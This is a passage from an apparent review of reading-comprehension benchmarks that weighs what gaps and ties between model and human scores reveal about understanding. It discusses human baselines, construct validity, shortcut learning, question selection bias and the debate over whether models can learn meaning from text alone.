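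Human scores cost far more to produce for books. A novel takes at least eight hours to read, so having one person read each of SagaScale's 103 novels would take more than 800 hours and cost over $13,000 at QuALITY's rate. Many of those novels are much longer than average, so the real cost would be higher.

A human baseline adds little when researchers only want to compare systems with each other, as most users of HotpotQA and MuSiQue now do. The ranking of two search methods is the same whether people score 78% or 85%. A baseline also adds little when a benchmark is meant to go beyond human ability, which is why Ying and colleagues exclude tests such as theorem proving and protein structure prediction from their recommendations.

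A small test is enough if the aim is only to show that the questions have answers. Forty-eight correct answers out of 50 would show that attentive people can do the task, and would clearly separate them from a model that scores 55%. Kang and colleagues point out that the high human scores in some image benchmarks served this purpose. Problems arise when someone later treats such a score as a precise target for models to beat.

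When models have nearly mastered a benchmark, money is usually better spent on checking its labels than on running a new human test. Vendrow and colleagues checked DROP and found that most of the leading models' errors came from faulty questions. A new human test on the uncleaned questions would have carried the same faults into the human score.

A paper reporting that models trail human readers, or have overtaken them, needs a human test large enough to detect the difference it reports. For novels, the cheapest solution is to hire people who have already read the book, as NoCha does.

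## What a gap between models and people shows about understanding

Even when researchers have tested enough people under fair conditions to be sure that models score lower, they still have to explain why. Models may lack something that human readers have, or the test's format and conditions may have kept them from using an ability they do have. If models score as well as people, the result is also ambiguous, because they may have learned to understand the texts, found shortcuts or seen the answers in training. Further tests can help distinguish these explanations, because each would lead to different results.

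| Result | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Models trail people | Models lack part of understanding | The gap remains on sound questions when both sides have the same text, time and format |
| Models trail people | Format or conditions differ | The gap shrinks when researchers remove the difference |
| Models match people | Models understand the texts | Scores hold up on new texts and reworded questions, fall without the passage, and come with sound reasons |
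| Models match people | Shortcuts or contamination | Scores fall on new or reworded questions, or stay high without the passage |

All of this presupposes some idea of what it means to understand a text, and few benchmark papers give one.

### Definitions of comprehension

Sugawara and colleagues cite a general definition from Burges (2013), under which a machine comprehends a passage if it can answer any question about the passage that most native speakers can answer, in a way those speakers would accept. By this standard, a wrong answer to such a question is a failure of comprehension, whatever its cause. But no benchmark contains every question, so what a gap between models and people shows depends on which questions the designers chose.

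Sugawara and colleagues take their own account from an influential theory in the psychology of reading, which describes three levels of representation. The surface structure is the words and grammar of the text. The textbase is the set of statements the text makes, with local links between them, such as who "she" refers to. The situation model is a coherent picture of what is going on, organised by time, place, cause, intention and objects, and draws on the reader's background knowledge as well as the text. In their example, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps. A reader needs the situation model to work out what would have happened if the mother had been awake, because the text never describes that case.

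They place multi-hop reasoning at the textbase level, since a reader can join two facts without a coherent picture of the whole text. So even if a model answered every HotpotQA question in the intended way, we would learn little about its situation model. Many of PRELUDE's items come closer to testing this, because the reader has to judge whether an invented event fits everything else about a character.

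Psychologists use "construct validity" to mean how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Sugawara and colleagues divide it into six aspects, including how well the questions cover the relevant skills, how reliable the scores are and how they relate to other measures. Of the six, they most want reading benchmarks to provide evidence that test-takers reach their answers by the intended process. Right answers alone can't provide this evidence, but the NoCha and PRELUDE teams gathered some of it by checking the models' explanations.

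Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for whether a benchmark is valid. But they say a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other valid test of the same task on the same kind of text, and researchers can check whether it does.

### New questions about old stories

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, tried something close to this with RACE. They object that benchmark designers look for questions that seem difficult. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look hard in the gym. Question writers also skip facts that people find obvious, even though a program may miss them. Dunietz and colleagues want designers to decide first what a reader should know after reading a certain kind of text, and then ask about all of it.

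"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" proposes a "template of understanding" for stories, with four kinds of question: where people and things are, what happens and in what order, how events cause other events, and how beliefs, wishes and emotions lead characters to act. In its example, a dog named Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A reader should know that Rover ends up in the house, that it is still raining, and that he went in because he would rather stay dry.

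They used the template to write 201 multiple-choice questions about two RACE stories, asking for each piece of information at least twice in different words. In one story, a man tricks Mr. Green into driving him home by pretending to guide him to a hotel. One question is what actually happened when the two drove together, and the reworded version is how the man's directions turned out. In the first column below, each question is scored separately, and in the second, a group of reworded questions counts as correct only if every answer in it was right.

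| Reader | Single questions | Groups of reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 96% | 93% |
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| Guessing | 15% | 4% |

XLNet had scored about 82% on RACE's own questions, well above the online workers' 73.3%. When given two versions of a question, it answered 37% of the individual versions correctly and got both right 20% of the time. It would have got both right about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37) if its two answers had been unrelated, and 37% of the time if it had got both right when it knew the fact and both wrong when it didn't. The actual rate was much closer to 14%, so many of its correct answers probably came from the wording or from luck.

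The experiment used only two stories, two human readers and one model from 2019. Its wrong options were also built from words in the passage, which would trouble any system that matches words. But the writers followed the template and did not keep only the questions that XLNet failed, so the gap is better evidence about the model than a gap produced by adversarial collection. The same procedure could show whether Qwen3-32B's 91.1% on RACE also depends on the original questions.

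### Gaps that reflect something missing

The best evidence that a model misunderstands a text is a drop in its score after a change that shouldn't affect a reader. Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered the scores of the 2017 SQuAD systems far more than it lowered people's scores. Contradictions are also strong evidence, because a reader who clearly understood the story would avoid them. For example, GPT-4o often gives both claims in a NoCha pair the same label.

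Even these results don't show which ability a model lacks. On NoLiMa, GPT-4o could draw the inferences when the texts were short, so its trouble with longer texts was in finding the right sentence. That is still a failure to understand the long text, but it needs a different remedy than a model that can't draw the inference at all.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a person, animal or machine knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall. But in experiments, they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface. They apparently knew about falling and dropped their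 toys because of poor motor control.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might be the reason. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language.

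Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fair: give machines human limits, give people the machines' limits, or adapt the task to each. Most of the paper's examples involve image recognition, but the suggestions also apply to reading. PRELUDE could test human readers on only the excerpts that models received. NAQANet adapted the task by removing the restriction to copied words that had held BERT back on DROP.

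Hu and Frank, cited by Ying and colleagues, found that the incidental demands of a task can hide abilities in the same way. A gap that disappears under equal conditions was due to performance, but one that remains may reflect missing competence or an obstacle nobody has thought of yet.

Errors in judging human ability also matter. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's (2013) term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. Comparing models with RACE's estimated human ceiling risks this mistake.

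### Different standards of proof

Some gaps arise because models and people require different amounts of evidence before accepting an inference. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 to list, as short statements, what each of 30 sentences stated or implied. Each model then had to reject any of its own inferences that were unsupported. About 280 people judged the statements as factual, deducible or wrong.

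Half of the sentences described social situations. On these, Mistral rejected 22.5% of its statements, while the majority of people rejected 7.0%. On the other half, which were shorter and more factual, Mistral rejected 14.8% and people 10.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were also more cautious about time. On the social sentences, they answered that two events had no clear order in 33.3% of cases, compared with 6.7% for people.

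These differences do not show that the models could not draw the inferences, since the models had produced the statements themselves. The instructions and worked examples also influenced how strict the models were, and De Santis and colleagues had no gold label other than the majority view. Students judged the social sentences and paid workers judged the rest, so part of the difference between the two halves may be due to the judges.

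Still, a model that requires much more evidence than people do before accepting an inference will miss part of what a story conveys, because writers leave things out and expect readers to fill them in. On NoCha, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not accept that John was the father of Emily's baby without explicit proof. Researchers could distinguish caution from a failure to see the inference by asking models how likely it is instead of whether it is true. A model that gave a 90% chance that John was the father would have understood the plot.

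### Questions chosen because models fail them

Yu and colleagues made a wide gap between people and models one of their five criteria for a good benchmark, SuperGLUE dropped tasks with small gaps, and the workers who wrote DROP's questions had to find ones that the BiDAF model got wrong. If designers look for questions that people can answer and models can't, the gap they report depends on how they chose the questions as well as on what the models can do.

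Selecting questions by who gets them wrong can create a gap between a person and a model that are equally accurate. Suppose each answers 85% of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent. The model fails 150 questions, and the person gets about 130 of those right. On a benchmark made of these 130, the person would score 100% and the model 0%. A benchmark made of the questions that the model got right and the person missed, also about 130, would reverse the scores. Bowman and Dahl make a related point in a footnote, that any model that makes errors could be tested only on its mistakes.

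Models such as o3 score far above people on garden-path sentences, which linguists study because people misread them. Nobody concludes from this gap that people do not understand English.

The clearest recent example is a benchmark from Google, although it is not mainly about reading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants. Its selection worked from both sides:

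- At least one of five leading models had to fail the original prompt at least once in four attempts.
- The task had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd.
- At least three of four people had to solve the original prompt.

No category covers reading a passage. The nearest is pragmatic reasoning, with 12 prompts about implied meaning, such as sarcasm.

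People answered correctly in 80.3% of attempts on all 315 candidate prompts and 90.8% on the 136 that were kept. Part of this rise comes from the filter, which kept only prompts that at least three of four people solved. If every candidate had been equally hard, with each person having an 80.3% chance of solving it, this filter would have raised the score to about 88% through luck alone. The candidates did differ in difficulty, and a later quality check removed many flawed ones, but four new people would probably score somewhat below 90.8% on the remaining prompts.

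Even so, models have largely overtaken people on these tasks. In single attempts, 12 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested scored above 90.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8%. Sixteen of the 18 were released after the selection ended, so the filter targeted earlier models.

Kelly and colleagues were more interested in reliability, so their main measure requires a model to solve all four prompts in a family four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4% of families and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for 18.6%. There is no comparable human score because each person saw only the original prompt and answered it once. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each of 16 independent attempts, all 16 would be right about 21% of the time. People would surely do better, because someone who can count mugs once can usually do it again, but nobody tested how much better.

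The tasks that were hardest for people also differed from those that were hardest for models. People scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and highest on visual ones (84%), while models scored highest on the mathematical and rule-following tasks (98%) and lowest on the visual ones (83%). Some of the human errors resemble those of weak reading systems. Three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, much as a weak system might name the wrong law on a SQuAD 2.0 question when the text does not contain the right one.

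Even when questions were selected by how models or people answered them, a gap shows that people can answer some questions a given model cannot, and developers can work on those. It doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary reading. To measure that, researchers have to fix the set of questions before they know how anyone will answer, as Dunietz and colleagues did with their template.

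### Scores that draw level

In *Text understanding in GPT-4 versus humans* (2025), Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani treat a closed gap between the model and people as evidence of understanding. They used the Discourse Comprehension Test, which clinicians give to people with brain damage. Each story is about 200 words long and has eight yes-or-no questions. Each question is about a main idea or a detail, and its answer is either stated or implied in the story. Clinical users keep the test out of public view, so the stories are unlikely to have been in GPT-4's training data, although one had appeared in an article.

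GPT-4 scored 96.6% on 11 stories, which is not a statistically significant difference from the 93.1% that 40 healthy adults scored in an earlier study. GPT-4 and the adults both did worst on implied details, which Shultz and colleagues see as another similarity. They regard correct inference as a critical test of understanding, and GPT-4 gave no answers that were definitely wrong.

GPT-4 declined to answer six of the 88 questions, replying that the story did not specify the information. All six were among the 44 questions with implied answers. Shultz and colleagues gave half a point for each, which put GPT-4 at 93.2% on the 44, ahead of people at 90.5%. Without the half points, it scored 86.4%. People had to say yes or no, so they could gain points by guessing where GPT-4 declined to answer. But they had five seconds to answer after a researcher told them the story, while GPT-4 had the whole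 text in its prompt. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could draw simple inferences from new stories, but it can't show whether GPT-4 or people were better at it.

Shultz and colleagues also cite GPT-4's results on three admission exams that include reading. It scored in the 93rd percentile on the SAT's reading and writing section, the 99th on the GRE's verbal section and the 97th on the LSAT. OpenAI removed questions that matched text in the training data, which barely changed the scores. However, the exams also test other skills, and the SAT was the exam on which students scored above chance without the passages. Testing GPT-4 with the passages hidden would show how much of its advantage comes from reading them.

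Creanga and Dinu (2026) report in *Reading Between the Lines* that models did better than people on a task that sounds more like real interpretation. They had 55 people write 335 short texts by hand in a classroom, so no model could have seen them. For each text, the writer first thought of a question to answer, then wrote the text, and then made up two other questions that could plausibly have prompted it. One text explains that anger or sadness often comes from unmet expectations and from feeling ignored. The writer's question was why people get upset, and one of the false ones was how small misunderstandings grow into big conflicts.

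Readers picked the original question from three options 60% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 76% of the time. Without options, the model's guesses were also closer in meaning to the original question than the readers' were. Creanga and Dinu conclude that the best models are better than people at recognising an author's intent.

The lead is too large to be a sampling accident, but it is unclear what it measures. The readers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.36, which suggests that many of the texts fit more than one of the questions. Someone can understand every word about anger and sadness and still choose the wrong question, because the right answer depends on what the writer did first. Gemini may have been better at predicting what a student would typically write down first. On average, the real question was closer in meaning to the text than the false ones,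 although Creanga and Dinu found no link between the similarity of the options and the models' choices. They did not report a partial-input test, in which the text is hidden. If a model could often pick the original question in such a test, much of its lead would come from patterns in how people invent questions.

Bowman and Dahl describe a similar way that benchmarks can lead to misleading reports of superhuman scores. Most Americans would say that someone who ate a burrito did not eat a sandwich, but some disagree. A person answering such a question gives their own judgement, while a model trained on thousands of labels can learn to predict the most common answer. The model will then score higher than almost any individual without reading any better.

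Similar mistakes would be stronger evidence than similar scores that a model reads as people do. Two readers who each answer 80% of questions correctly will be both right or both wrong on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they match on many more than that, the same questions must be hard for both. But a model can understand a text without making the same errors as people. For example, a model that is never fooled by garden-path sentences reads them differently from people and more accurately.

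### Shortcuts that nobody has found

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, use a test of arguments to explain why a near-human score may be little evidence of understanding. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The task is to choose which statement fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT came close to human scores on this test, but researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right choice. When they changed the data to remove this clue, BERT's score fell almost to chance.

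Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models can use patterns far too subtle for people to notice. They raise the possibility that every test will contain patterns that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. Tests that work for people may therefore be invalid for machines. A student who correctly answers questions about a novel has almost certainly followed the story, but this inference rests on what psychologists know about people.

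The suspicion that a high score comes from a shortcut is reasonable, since researchers found shortcuts in SQuAD, HotpotQA and many other benchmarks after models had scored well on them. But it does not adequately explain any particular score, because an undiscovered shortcut could account for any success. The suspicion becomes testable when someone names the pattern and removes it, as the researchers did with "not". GPT-5's perfect score on the 40 statements about kissing and deceiving would be simple to check this way, because software could generate thousands of new statements with other names, verbs and word orders. If the score held, contamination could not explain it, and each further variation would make a shortcut less likely.

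Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if such patterns gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding. For a benchmark, the answer depends on how widely the method works. Choosing the option without "not" works on one dataset, but a method that correctly answers questions about any new story, however they are worded, is hard to distinguish from comprehension by its results.

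### Learning meaning from text alone

Some critics hold that no test score could show that a language model understands. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define understanding as recovering the intent behind an expression. They argue that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, describe the thought experiment behind this argument. An intelligent octopus intercepts the messages between two people and poses as one of them. Its replies are convincing until the other person needs instructions for making a weapon from sticks to fight off a bear. The octopus cannot provide them, and the earlier exchanges turn out to have made sense only because the human reader supplied the meaning.

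Sahlgren and Carlsson reply that most people would also fail, because they have never fought a bear. They argue that the octopus lacks experience of the subject, which is different from being unable to learn meaning from text. They also point out that defining understanding as recognising intent has an odd consequence, because a scripted program that books restaurant tables would then understand language more fully than a model with near-human reading-comprehension scores. In their view, "understanding" covers several abilities: using language coherently, connecting it to things in the world, and grasping what other people intend. They would ask how much and in what way a model understands.

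Their reply weakens the octopus example more than the principle behind it, since the failure to explain bear defence was only an illustration. If the principle is right, reading benchmarks are irrelevant to whether models understand, and XLNet's 37% and GPT-5's 100% would both come from systems that understand nothing. Strictly, though, the argument applies only to models trained on text alone, and many leading models now also work with images. *Language writ large* argues that text-only models lack sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words to things through the senses and action. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behaviour, which is closer to what reading benchmarks assume.

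Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, thinks that behaviour will not settle whether models understand, and that their successes and failures reveal little until researchers know how they work inside. Pavlick acknowledges that this is a higher standard than anyone applies to people, but it applies equally to claims that models understand and claims that they don't. Some experiments already examine models' inner workings. In one, researchers altered a model's stored knowledge so that the physicist Pierre Curie's field became medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match.

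A similar experiment could test for a situation model in Sugawara and colleagues' sense. Researchers would have a model read the story about Ruth, change its internal record of the ferry so that the boat was still at the quay, and then ask where she ate that evening. If the model had connected the events in the story, its answer should change from the inn to Skarvoy. If only its answers about the ferry changed, it had probably stored the sentences as separate facts, even if it had answered every question about the original story correctly.
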